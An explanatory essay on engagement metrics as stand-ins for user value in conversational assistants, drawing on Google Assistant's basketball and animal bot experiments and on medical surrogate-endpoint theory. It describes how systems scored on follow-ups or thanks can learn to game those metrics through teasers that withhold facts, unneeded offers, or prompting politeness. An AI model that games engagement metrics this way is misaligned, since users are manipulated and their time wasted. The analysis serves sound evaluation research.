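# Engagement metrics as stand-ins for user value in conversational assistants

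## What the metrics count and what they are meant to stand for

Engagement metrics measure what people do with a product, including how long they stay, whether they come back, and which suggestions they take up. Companies that run conversational assistants such as Google Assistant, Alexa or ChatGPT log the conversations and use counts from those logs to judge and change their systems. They want to know whether a conversation was worthwhile for the user, but the logs don't record that, so they use the counts instead. Statisticians call a quantity measured in place of the one they care about a surrogate, and a count or rate used in place of a conversation's worth is a surrogate metric.

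In a hypothetical exchange, a user asks a voice assistant how long to boil an egg. The assistant answers that seven minutes gives a soft yolk, and asks whether the user would like a recipe for egg salad. The user says no. The assistant then asks whether to set a timer for seven minutes, and the user says yes. The assistant starts the timer, and the user says "thank you".

A turn is one contribution by either side, and this conversation has seven, four of them the user's. The opening question counts only towards the conversation length, which is the number of turns. The assistant makes two offers, which are proposals of further content or help that the user did not ask for. "No" is a non-cooperative response, a next turn that declines the assistant's question or offer, while "Yes" is a cooperative response, one that takes it up. Both labels come from *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue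 using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies Google Assistant's conversations about animals. The cooperation rate is the share of the assistant's questions and offers that get a cooperative response, here one in two. "Thank you" is explicit feedback, a direct judgement of a response, which a user can also give by pressing a button or saying "shut up". The follow-up rate is the share of assistant turns after which the user says something more within a set time, and it is 100 per cent here if the user always replied within that time.

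The offer of egg salad helped no one, yet it made the conversation two turns longer and halved the cooperation rate. If the user had gone to boil the egg after hearing "seven minutes", the egg might have been just as good, but the log would contain two turns, one unanswered offer and a follow-up rate of zero.

### What a search engine has and an assistant lacks

When a search engine shows a page of results, the user chooses one by clicking on it. This takes no extra effort, because clicking is how the user gets to the page. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), who wanted to learn from the behaviour of Amazon Alexa users without asking them for feedback, noted in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* that companies usually do this with browsing, purchases and clicks. An assistant gives a single answer in words, so the user has no results to click on.

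The remaining evidence is how people behave around the answer. Park and colleagues listed signs of dissatisfaction: the user cuts the assistant off, cancels, leaves before the task is done, begins the next request with "no" or "I said", or repeats the request in simpler words. Success mostly leaves no sign, which makes it hard to distinguish from a user giving up.

*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an AI system for advice on buying something. In 49 of them, the user never came back to the subject. None of the users reported completing a purchase or committed to one after the advice, so the conversations don't show who followed the advice and who ignored it. Counting turns would overstate how often users returned to the subject, since 23 conversations had at least two user turns but only 18 had a later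 turn about the purchase.

Companies can ask users for feedback. Park and colleagues point out that such requests add friction to the experience, whereas behavioural data is easy to collect but noisy. Few users volunteer a verdict; in the Google Assistant logs, turns with explicit praise or complaint were about a tenth as common as other follow-ups. The users who do are unlikely to be typical. Companies therefore also pay raters to converse with an assistant or judge its responses. Raters give a verdict on every conversation, but they have no need of their own for the assistant to meet.

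### Value, approval and use

User value is what the user gets from a conversation in their own considered judgement, including their judgement afterwards. It is what psychologists call a construct, an abstract quantity that can be measured only by choosing something observable to represent it. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 122 studies of systems that help users with a task. It found that researchers often do not report clearly how they measured a construct, and that they measure the same construct in different ways, so two studies that report "satisfaction" may have measured different things.

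Two substitutes for user value are so common that they can be mistaken for it. The first is momentary approval, such as thanks, a thumbs-up or a five-star rating at the end of a conversation. People give it before they have acted on what they heard. A user may thank an assistant for a confident answer about a tax deadline and find out in April that the date was wrong. Another may be annoyed to hear that their business plan has a flaw, then be glad a month later that they were told. The second substitute is use, which includes conversation length, return visits and daily activity. Someone may use an assistant every day because it helps, because it came with their phone, or out of a habit they would rather not have.

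The internet industry has mostly aimed at use. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the working knowledge of experimenters from 15 online platforms. Their standard problem was how to predict daily active users six months ahead from a week of clicks, comments and return visits. They add that chatbots may raise a similar problem, where the change is to the language model or its standing instructions rather than to a ranking algorithm. The problem is hard, but even a perfect solution would only give a company a reliable forecast of use, without showing whether that use was valuable to users.

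### Why people may take more of what they value less

The usual argument for skipping that step is that people know what they want and their behaviour shows it. Economists call this revealed preference. On this view, a user who carries on talking must value the conversation more than whatever else they could be doing.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato crisps that a guest has emptied. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The host cannot tell which from the empty bowl, and even a kind host who guesses wrong makes things worse.

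Their model of an online platform gives the user two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide whether to continue. The reflective self benefits from the items until it has had enough, after which each further item takes time it could have spent elsewhere.

Suppose each item is worth 2 to the reflective self while its interest lasts, the time spent on it would be worth 1 elsewhere, and interest lasts for five items on average. Without the impulsive self, a session averages five items and leaves the user 5 ahead. The platform can double the average session to ten items in two ways. It can improve the content until it holds the reflective self for ten items, which leaves the user 10 ahead. Or it can keep the quality the same and make each item more "moreish", the paper's word for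 the pull of one more crisp, so that the impulsive self continues for another five items after the reflective self has lost interest. Those five items bring the user nothing and take up time that would have been worth 5 elsewhere, which cancels the gain from the first five.

Let v be the value of an item, W the value of spending the time elsewhere, q the chance that reflective interest survives each item, and p the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The expected length of a session is then 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and its expected net value is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). Raising p lengthens the session and lowers its value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform varies only p, or moreishness, sessions are longest at the setting where the user's expected net value is zero. Beyond that setting, the reflective self, who decides whether to visit at all, stops coming. As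 the company raised p, it would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

Engagement can still be informative. When better content is also harder to stop consuming, as it often is, value and session length rise together up to a point and then diverge. The argument applies even to a platform that isn't greedy. The one in the model wants its users to be happy but wrongly assumes that their behaviour shows what they prefer. One can object that the reflective self is no more the real person than the impulsive one, and that people sometimes regret evenings they enjoyed. Defining user value by considered judgement is a choice to side with the reflective self, as Kleinberg and colleagues do.

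The model describes a feed, where the next item appears without the user asking for it. Someone talking to an assistant usually has to think of the next question, and that pause gives the reflective self a chance to leave. When the assistant offers to do something more, the user can just answer "yes", which removes most of that effort. The worry therefore applies most strongly to the turns that the cooperation rate and the follow-up rate count.

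### Two kinds of agreement

Suppose a company finds that a metric correlates with value within one system, for example that conversations ending in thanks are, on the whole, better. This doesn't establish that a change that increases thanks also makes conversations better. To check that, the company needs to know how the change affected both the metric and value.

*The Wizard of Curiosities* (2023) reports a small A/B test of an Alexa assistant that helped users with a task. Users were randomly assigned to a version that offered fun facts along the way or one that didn't, and were asked at the end to rate the conversation from 1 to 5. In the version with facts, users who accepted at least one gave an average rating of 3.94, and those who refused or ignored them all gave 3.55, a difference of about 0.4 points. But users who accepted a fact were probably already enjoying themselves. Across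 all its users, the version with facts averaged 3.83, compared with 3.62 for the version without them. That gain of about 0.2 points is half the difference found within the first version. It also excludes conversations of fewer than three turns, so it leaves out anyone who quit at once.

In that case the two comparisons at least showed differences in the same direction. *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces* (2024) describes a six-week A/B test that compared an assistant with a similar feature to the same assistant without it. With the feature, conversations were 37 per cent longer and users' ratings were 40 per cent higher. Length was a fair guide to approval in this test, which covered only one change to one assistant.

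Comparisons within one version of an assistant and comparisons between versions can also lead to opposite conclusions, as an example with small numbers can show. Suppose someone carefully interviews each user a week later and establishes which conversations were good.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Good conversations in 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Share of good conversations that end in thanks | 30% | 50% |
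| Share of bad conversations that end in thanks | 5% | 10% |
| Thanks in 100 conversations | 18 + 2 = 20 | 25 + 5 = 30 |
| Good ones among those with thanks | 18 of 20 (90%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Good ones among those without | 42 of 80 (53%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

Thanks rise by half from System A to System B, while good conversations fall from 60 to 50. Yet within each system, thanks are strongly associated with good conversations, so a company that checked the metric in System A would be satisfied with it, and even more satisfied after checking it in System B. Thanks might rise because System B, for instance, ends every answer with "happy to help!", which prompts people to reply politely whether or not it helped them.

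### What medicine learned about surrogates

Medical researchers met this problem first, because it takes years to see whether patients live longer, while tumour size or blood pressure can be measured now. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for such surrogate measures, which *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) sets out alongside its many successors. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. Most importantly, once a patient's surrogate is known, knowing which treatment the patient had must add nothing to the prediction, so the surrogate has to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome.

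Thanks fail that condition in the example because, even when we know whether a conversation ended in thanks, knowing which system it came from helps a good deal in predicting whether it was good. Among conversations that ended in thanks, 90 per cent were good in System A and 83 per cent in System B, and the gap is wider among the rest.

Few real surrogates would meet the criteria either. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for reporting trials, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a marker can meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for others.

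In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known case in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. Patients with irregular heart rhythms died of heart disease more often, and regulators approved a drug that suppressed those rhythms. Later trials found that the drug significantly raised the risk of cardiac death.

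They list three ways this can happen, and each has a plausible counterpart in an assistant. First, the treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A new version might flatter its users, which brings thanks, but also check its facts less, which does not show until later. Second, something else may drive both the surrogate and the outcome. Patient people might say thank you more and also get more out of an assistant, even though neither affects the other. Third, the two effects may fall on different people. Chatty users might thank the new version more often while users in a hurry get less from it.

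Medicine's best check on a surrogate is to compare many trials and see whether treatments that changed the surrogate more also changed the outcome more. Weir and Taylor distinguish this trial-level agreement from agreement among individual patients, and quote guidance for NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to pay for, that patient-level association alone "is not sufficient". The equivalent for an assistant would be a set of A/B tests in which the company logged the metric and later asked users how valuable the conversation had been. Twenty such tests would be better evidence of whether users' thanks measure value than a million conversations from one system.

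### Combining several signals

A single signal is a weak basis for a forecast, so economists have developed a way to combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two datasets. One is historical and contains both the short-term signals and the eventual outcome. The other comes from an experiment that ended before the outcome could be measured. They use the historical data to estimate the average outcome for each combination of signals, and this prediction is the surrogate index. They then compute the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated with the untreated.

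Researchers tested whether early signals could predict long-term outcomes using nine years of records from a job-training programme in California. They hid the long-term results at one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data. To make the prediction, they used the relationship between early signals and long-term outcomes at three other sites. The prediction came close to the true long-run effect.

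The method rests on three assumptions. Assignment to the treatment must be as good as random, which an A/B test guarantees. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the signals, which is Prentice's condition. The signals must also relate to the outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

The index gives the wrong result for the two invented assistants. In System A's records, a conversation with thanks has a 90 per cent chance of being good, and one without thanks has a 52.5 per cent chance. If we apply those figures to System B, where users give thanks in 30 conversations out of 100, the index predicts about 64 good conversations, four more than for System A. The true number is 50. Adding more signals would help only if some of them reflected whatever made System B worse, and Athey and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment without the final outcome cannot test the assumption.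 They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. The job-training researchers could check their index this way because employment records existed, but there are no similar records of user value unless a company asks its users.

Short-run signals seldom point the wrong way in practice, according to the experimenters whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. The experimenters also thought that published work exaggerates reversals because they make better stories, though they conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce.

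However, the exceptions are concentrated in certain kinds of change, including changes to the quality of content. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their queries to get the same task done, then gradually came back less. Facebook switched off some of its safeguards against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Changing what an assistant says nearly always changes the quality of its content, so the reassuring average is probably a poor guide to assistants. All these tests also measured long-run outcomes by use, so they don't show how often short-run signals are misleading about value.

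### Monitoring, choosing, training

Whether a flawed surrogate does harm depends on how a company uses it. The least harmful use is monitoring, where the company watches for problems without changing the system. If a fault cut System A's good conversations from 60 to 40 in 100, thanks would drop from 20 to 15, and someone would investigate. Monitoring only requires thanks to agree with good conversations within one system, provided that people's readiness to say thank you doesn't change.

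Choosing between versions requires more of a metric, because the company acts on the difference between two systems, and those systems may differ in that same readiness, as A and B do. One wrong choice may not matter much, but Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with over ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. If the version with the better number always wins, changes that raise the metric without raising value will accumulate alongside the real improvements. Sigerson and colleagues also describe how a metric can stop predicting long-term engagement once a team targets it. Even if engagement at day 7 predicted engagement at day 60 in every past experiment, a team that sends everyone a notification every seventh day will raise the day-7 figure, which will then no longer predict the day-60 one.

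Training puts the most pressure on a surrogate. The company typically builds a reward model, which learns from past data to predict a score for a response, such as the chance that the user will say thanks or carry on talking. The company then uses the predicted score to select responses or to adjust the assistant. An A/B test compares two versions that people designed, usually with some idea of why the new one should be better, whereas training searches a vast range of possible responses for whatever scores well and can find ones nobody had thought of. If the score is the follow-up rate, a response can score well by including a teaser, a statement added to prompt the user's next question, such as "there is one mistake almost everyone makes with soft-boiled eggs". The user asks what the mistake is and the rate goes up, though the assistant could have explained it in the first answer.

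Scoring System A on thanks would put more pressure on it to make people readier to say thank you than to improve its conversations. If every conversation became good and people thanked it as readily as before, thanks would rise only from 20 to 30 in 100. System B already gets 30, with half of its conversations bad. Making people readier to say thank you could raise the figure as far as 100, and is probably easier to learn.

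## Google Assistant's basketball conversations, 2018 to 2019

In 2018, Google Assistant ordinarily answered a request for a basketball result with only the result. For a small share of users, Google added a bot that gave the result and then continued the conversation, perhaps with a remark about the top scorer. The test lasted a full NBA season. Szpektor, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Composition for Conversational Domain Exploration*, describe it as the first test they know of in which a commercial assistant held open-ended conversations with real users.

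Google is phasing out Assistant. Li (2026), in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*, reported in September that Google was moving phone users from Assistant to its successor, Gemini. Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, gives 2 August 2027 as the cutoff for home devices.

### How the bot built its replies

The researchers designed the bot for people who want to know more about a subject but may have no particular question. It builds each reply from separate utterances, usually one sentence each. Several programs, called content providers, propose candidates for the first utterance, and a trained model, called the dialogue manager, scores them and picks one. The providers then propose candidates for the next utterance, taking into account what the reply already contains. This repeats until ending the reply scores higher than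 any candidate or the reply reaches a fixed maximum length. A final step makes the utterances read more smoothly together, for instance by replacing a player's repeated name with "he".

When a user asks who won the Warriors game, the bot first picks an utterance with the score. In the second round it might pick "Stephen Curry was the top scorer in the game", and in the third it might stop.

Some providers supply information, such as facts from Google's database, comparisons between teams, and sentences from websites. Others are meant to keep the conversation going. The teaser provider leaves out part of an interesting fact, for example by shortening "Stephen Curry was the Warriors' top scorer with 42 points" to "Stephen Curry was the Warriors' top scorer." Another provider changes the focus, for example from a team to one of its players. If the user had asked about the team, the shortened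 remark about Curry does both. The bot could also ask questions, such as who the user thought would win.

The researchers argue that teasers let interested users ask for the rest and spare everyone else from hearing it. This matters on a speaker, where users can't skim. The drawback is that interested users have to ask for a number the bot already had.

The dialogue manager learned from raters' scores. About a dozen raters held about 1,500 conversations and scored every candidate utterance from −3 to 7, which produced about 150,000 examples. So the bot wasn't trained to get replies from real users. Google tried reinforcement learning only later, in conversations about animals.

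Raters also compared the finished bot with the ordinary Assistant, without knowing which they were talking to. Across 200 conversations of at least three turns each, they gave the ordinary Assistant an average of 3.89 out of 5 and the bot 4.45. Szpektor and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the extra information and partly to the bot's better use of context when a question was vague, so the score doesn't show how much the extra information was worth by itself. They also acknowledge the limits of using raters, who are not rushing to work and will keep talking to a bot after the conversation has turned awkward.

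### The season-long test

Google randomly assigned a small percentage of Assistant's users to the bot and an equal percentage to the ordinary version, and kept them in the same groups for the 2018–2019 season. The bot took over whenever a user in the first group asked about an NBA team. Users did not know which version they had.

For product reasons, Google switched off the bot's questions and news items in the main test. The bot's replies could still lead people to say more, but it did not ask them anything. A user's follow-up in this test is therefore better evidence of initiative than a "yes" to an offer would be.

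The researchers call their measures "surrogate metrics", but they wanted to use them to assess engagement. They published the results as relative changes, so a follow-up rate of 30 per cent, for example, would have risen to about 30.9 per cent.

| Metric | What the researchers counted | Change with the bot |
|---|---|---|
| NBA queries | Daily user queries that mention something to do with the NBA or invite a reply about it | +3.9% |
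| Follow-up rate | Share of bot turns followed by user input in less than 100 seconds | +2.9% |
| NBA follow-up rate | Share of bot turns followed by an NBA query | +4.2% |
| Other-sports follow-up rate | Share of bot turns followed by a query about another sport | +3.1% |
| Positive feedback | Follow-ups with a phrase from a list of thanks and praise, such as "thank you" or "wonderful" | +15.6% |
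| Negative feedback | Follow-ups with a phrase from a list of complaints, such as "stop" or "shut up" | +23.5% |

The researchers drew both phrase lists from users' logs. Every change except the rise in positive feedback was significant (p < 0.01), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred tests.

The 100-second limit is a judgement call. Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues at Amazon (2019) ended an Alexa session after a gap of 45 seconds in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*. Because the follow-up rate is defined to count any input, a longer limit includes users who stop to think, but also those who hear the score and ask about the weather 90 seconds later.

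"Shut up" counts as a follow-up, so a user who says it raises both the follow-up rate and the negative feedback. This can't account for much of the result, because explicit feedback was rare. The NBA follow-up rate, which excludes "shut up" on its own, also rose more than the general rate.

### Whether more queries show that users liked the bot

Szpektor and colleagues take the rise in NBA queries as "a strong indication that, overall, users like the enriched responses". But queries can also rise because results get worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's Bing that gave people very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30 per cent because they clicked on more advertisements.

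Kohavi and colleagues concluded that a search engine should not judge changes by the number of queries alone. They split that number into sessions per user, which should rise because satisfied users come back, and queries per session, which should usually fall as long as people still finish what they came to do.

Basketball conversations can differ from search, because a fan who is idly exploring the league has no task to finish and may enjoy asking ten questions. But the bot took over for anyone who asked about a team, including people who only wanted to know when the game started.

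The same split would help interpret Google's result. Suppose that a conversation starts with one NBA query and that each reply has the same chance, f, of drawing another. The conversation then contains 1/(1 − f) NBA queries on average. If f was 47 per cent for the ordinary Assistant, a relative rise of 4.2 per cent in f would lengthen conversations by about 3.9 per cent. That would account for all the extra queries, even if users started no more conversations than before. If f was 30 per cent, conversations would lengthen by only about 1.8 per cent, and users must also have started about 2 per cent more of them. The second case would reflect much better on the bot, but relative changes alone aren't enough to tell which case is right.

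A user may ask again because the bot misunderstood the first question. Szpektor and colleagues print a conversation in which a user asks whether the Rockets beat the Warriors, when they play next, and how many points James Harden scored. The user means last night's game, but the bot gives Harden's total and averages for the season. The user asks again, adding "last night against the Warriors", and learns that he scored 28.

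The researchers use this exchange to illustrate an error in tracking the subject of a conversation. They don't connect it with their metrics, but the error would have improved both the query count and the follow-up rate if the user asked each question promptly and left after the last answer. The log would then contain four NBA queries, with follow-ups to three of the bot's four turns, a rate of 75 per cent. If the bot had understood the first time, there would have been three queries and a rate of 67 per cent.

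The evidence does not show that mistakes produced the season's results. The bot tracked the subject correctly in 92 per cent of test cases, and the best achievable figure was 95 per cent because the human labellers sometimes disagreed. The ordinary Assistant also misunderstood people, perhaps more often, judging by how raters assessed its grasp of context. The bot may have reduced the number of follow-ups that corrected misunderstandings, in which case the follow-up rate understates how well it did. To find out, someone would have to separate those corrections from the other follow-ups.

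In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify user messages from a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 27 per cent of the messages opened a conversation and 40 per cent were new requests. Another 27 per cent retried an earlier request with a correction or more detail, 5 per cent repeated the earlier request, and just over 1 per cent were praise. About 43 per cent of follow-up messages were therefore further attempts at something the user had already asked for.

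That share can't be applied to basketball questions, because people ask ChatGPT for essays and code, which take more attempts than looking up a score. Adding a detail also doesn't always mean the first answer was bad. Still, simply counting follow-ups in those ChatGPT conversations would have recorded a lot of rework as engagement.

Amazon treated repeated attempts as a defect to remove. Ponnusamy and colleagues searched three months of Alexa logs for rewordings that tended to succeed where the original request had failed. Their system applied these rewordings automatically, changing a request that Alexa had transcribed as "play maj and dragons" to "play imagine dragons". In live A/B tests, this cut the defect rate for the affected requests by more than 30 per cent. They marked a session that ended in "stop" as a failure, and one that ended without any sign of trouble as a success. If a user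 hears the score and puts the phone away, Amazon's rule counts the session as a success, while Google's follow-up rate counts the reply as one that nobody followed up.

### Teasers and changes of focus

Szpektor and colleagues also looked at which additions to a reply made people say more. Adding a fact to the first reply raised the NBA follow-up rate by 2.5 per cent, while adding a teaser raised it by 13 per cent. The follow-up rate after replies that changed the focus was 17 per cent higher than with the ordinary Assistant. These appear to be the first measurements, on real users of a commercial assistant, of a technique that ChatGPT's users encountered in 2025 and 2026.

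The wide gap between 2.5 and 13 doesn't come from separate randomized tests of each addition. The dialogue manager chose what to say based on the conversation, and the teaser provider drew on facts ranked as especially interesting. A teaser was therefore more likely when a player had done something remarkable, and people may ask more questions about remarkable games anyway. The figures for teasers and focus changes also overlap, because one sentence can be both.

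Even if the teaser caused the whole increase, some of the extra follow-ups were probably just requests for the missing number. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), a study of people's conversations with chatbots, classes a request for information missing from the previous answer as negative feedback. By that standard, "how many points did he score?" could be a complaint about the reply that Google's researchers counted as engaging. Neither label fits every case, because some users may be annoyed at having to ask, while others may not have thought about Curry's points until the bot brought him up.

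In one conversation from the experiment, a user asks about the Indiana Pacers' next game, and the bot adds that Victor Oladipo "contributed less than usual" in the last one. The user asks how many rebounds he had. The bot gives the number and adds that he also had 18 points and an assist. The user then asks how many points he had, and the bot repeats that it was 18. Both follow-up questions count equally as engagement, although the first seems to show that the teaser about Oladipo made the user curious, while the user presumably asked the second because they missed what the bot had just said.

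The argument for changing the focus is that people may not know what there is to ask. In another conversation, the bot answers a question about a Golden State game and mentions that Klay Thompson was the top scorer, and the user asks what happened to Kevin Durant. That user was wondering about Durant and might not otherwise have asked. But when the bot mentions Kyle Kuzma in an answer about the Lakers and the Nets, the user asks who he is. It's hard to say whether that user is intrigued or merely puzzled by an unexplained name.

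In a separate two-week experiment, Google let the bot ask users questions in its first reply. Users reacted to more than half of the questions. When the bot asked one user whether they planned to watch the game, the user invited it to come over and watch with them. The researchers interpreted such reactions as a sign that users wanted social conversation. This is plausible, but people tend to respond to a direct question whether or not they wanted to be asked.

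### Complaints and the length of replies

Negative feedback rose by 23.5 per cent, the largest change in the results. The rise in thanks could more easily be due to chance. Even if both rises are real, the bot added more thanks than complaints only if users of the ordinary Assistant thanked it more than about one and a half times as often as they complained.

Szpektor and colleagues explain the complaints by saying that some users want only direct answers, and that the same person might enjoy a chat about basketball at home but not at work. If so, the average rise in engagement combines users who benefited from the bot with users it irritated, which is one way a surrogate can mislead.

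Replies of more than two utterances significantly increased negative feedback on voice-only devices such as the Google Home speaker. Early in the experiment, the researchers therefore capped replies at two utterances on those devices and left the limit at three on devices with a screen. An unwanted sentence is easier to ignore on a phone than on a speaker, where the listener has to sit through it or say "stop". The gains in queries and follow-ups were larger on devices with a screen.

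A user who says "stop" may be complaining or may only have heard enough. The ordinary Assistant's short answers gave people less to interrupt. But users who interrupt because they already have their answer and don't want the rest are the kind the researchers had in mind, so the cap was sensible either way.

The researchers planned to adapt the bot to the user and the situation. The phrase lists would help with people who complained aloud about the extra sentences, but not with those who silently put up with them.

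## Google Assistant's animal conversations, 2021 to 2022

Google's next bot talked about animals. When someone asked Assistant a question such as "How does a lion sound?", the bot took over and then offered more sounds, facts and quizzes. Cohen and colleagues describe it in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*. Two of them, Cohen and Boutilier (2023), gave a shorter public account a year later in *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations*.

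Google had switched off the basketball bot's questions for its main test, but the animal bot asked questions freely, so users' "yes" and "no" answers became a large part of the evidence about whether people liked it. In the A/B test, a small, randomly chosen percentage of Assistant users got a bot that had learned to plan several turns ahead. Other users got the existing animal bot, which chose each reply for its immediate appeal.

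### How the bot learned to plan

Like the basketball bot, both bots built a reply by choosing one utterance at a time from the candidates that the content providers proposed. The new bot differed in that its dialogue manager scored the candidates using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards which choices lead to good results over a series of steps.

At each step, the manager starts from a state, s, which is a list of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing the user's and the assistant's turns so far. The manager then picks an action, a, which is one of the candidate utterances. An assistant could in principle say anything, so the researchers limited the choice to what the providers proposed at that step. In most reinforcement learning, the same actions are available in every state. Here the proposals change from step to step, so the researchers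 used a version of Q-learning called stochastic action Q-learning, or SAQL.

The reward, r, is a rater's score, on the same scale as for the basketball bot. What the manager tries to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of this reward and all later ones, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next score would count in the manager's choices, while near 1, all the scores in the conversation would count almost equally.

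Q(s, a) is the manager's estimate of the return if it says a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. Each example in the training data shows a state, an utterance, its score and the state that followed, s′. Q-learning uses it to correct the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the candidates a′ available in the new state, and α sets the size of the correction.

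Suppose a user has just heard a lion roar, and γ is 0.8. Playing another animal's sound scores 5 now, and the best continuation is worth 4, for a total of 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2. Giving a fact about lions followed by a question scores only 3 now, but the best continuation is worth 9, for a total of 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 10.2. A manager that considers only the immediate score plays the sound, while one that plans ahead chooses the fact. If the planning manager's estimate for the fact was 8 and α is 0.1, this example moves the estimate a tenth of the way to 10.2, or to 8.22.

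The new manager was trained on conversations that raters had held with an earlier one, so it learned from the earlier manager's choices. The reward did not depend on real users' answers, such as a "yes", or on how long they kept talking. Google used those signals only afterwards, to choose which of eight trained models to deploy. In the terms used earlier, this was choosing with surrogate metrics rather than training on them.

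The reward still indirectly rewarded the bot for prolonging conversations. If raters usually give positive scores, each further turn adds to the return. With a constant score of 5 and a γ of 0.8, the discounted return is about 14.8 for four steps and 18.4 for six. A bot that maximises this return will tend to favour choices predicted to lead to more turns, unless those turns would score below zero.

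### What Google measured

The researchers used five surrogate metrics. The table gives the live results for SAQL-RNN, the model they deployed. "RNN" stands for recurrent neural network, which processes text in order and keeps a running summary.

| Metric | What it counts | Change from the existing bot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | Turns in a conversation | +30% |
| Cooperative responses | Replies such as "Tell me about lions" to "Which animal do you want to hear about next?" | +8% |
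| Non-cooperative responses | Replies such as "No" to "Do you want to hear more?" | +112% |
| Explicit positive feedback | Phrases such as "Thank you, Google" or "I'm happy" | +32% |
| Explicit negative feedback | Phrases such as "Shut up" or "Stop" | −18% |

Cohen and colleagues give the rise in length as 30 per cent in their table and 32 per cent in their text. They do not report significance tests for the live results, so it is hard to know how far to trust a difference of a few per cent. The doubling of refusals is much too large for this to be a concern. Cohen and Boutilier give figures for the other four metrics but describe the rise in refusals only as "large".

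When the assistant asks a question or makes an offer, the user's next response can take it up, decline it, or ignore it, either by asking for something unrelated or by saying nothing. For example, a user who answers "Do you want to hear more about lions?" with "Make a dog sound" has neither explicitly accepted nor refused. If C, N and U are the numbers of questions and offers taken up, declined and ignored, an analyst has to decide whether the cooperation rate is C/(C + N), which leaves out the ignored ones, or C/(C + N + U), which counts them like refusals.

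The choice of which replies to count can change the result a great deal. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 395 proposals about how to proceed that the assistant made in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used language models to find the proposals and classify the replies. Users accepted 200, mostly by carrying on as proposed without saying that they agreed. They rejected 14, ignored 96 and changed the other 85. The cooperation rate is 93 per cent if only acceptances and rejections count, and 51 per cent if all the proposals do. These percentages don't carry over to offers of animal facts, because the proposals were about how to do a task, but users in typed conversations clearly ignore many more proposals than they refuse.

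*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that someone using a web search engine can skip a question and go straight to the results, while someone using a speech-only system may not be able to. Some of the refusals Google logged could therefore have come from users who would have ignored the question on a screen.

### How many of the extra questions people wanted

Cohen and colleagues report that the cooperation rate fell by 9.5 per cent with the deployed model. They don't give the earlier rate, but readers can calculate it from the published changes under three assumptions, none of which they confirm. These are that the cooperation rate is C/(C + N), that the 9.5 per cent is a relative fall, and that the figures for accepted and refused questions have the same denominator.

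If the existing bot's cooperation rate was x, its users accepted a share x of the questions they answered and refused 1 − x. The new bot multiplied acceptances by 1.08 and refusals by 2.12, so its rate was 1.08x/(1.08x + 2.12(1 − x)). Setting this equal to 0.905x gives x ≈ 0.89. The rate therefore fell from about 89 per cent to about 81 per cent, and the number of answered questions rose by about 19 per cent.

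That last figure agrees with Cohen and Boutilier's separate report that the new bot ended 20 per cent more turns in questions, which suggests that the response figures in the table are shares of turns. If they were counts per conversation, the bot would have asked questions less often per turn than before, because conversations grew 30 per cent longer. That wouldn't fit the researchers' description of a bot that took more risks by asking.

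If the figures are shares of turns, multiplying them by the growth in length gives the totals for the same number of conversations.

| | Existing bot | New bot, same number of turns | New bot, same number of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 89 | 96 | 125 |
| Refused | 11 | 23 | 30 |
| All answered questions | 100 | 119 | 155 |
| Share accepted | 89% | 81% | 81% |
| Accepted among the additional ones | | 7 of 19 (37%) | 36 of 55 (65%) |

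Over the same number of turns, the new bot asked more questions than the old one, and users accepted only about 37 per cent of the additional questions. Its overall acceptance rate was still 81 per cent, nearly as high as the old bot's, because most of its questions were ones the old bot would also have asked, or ones much like them.

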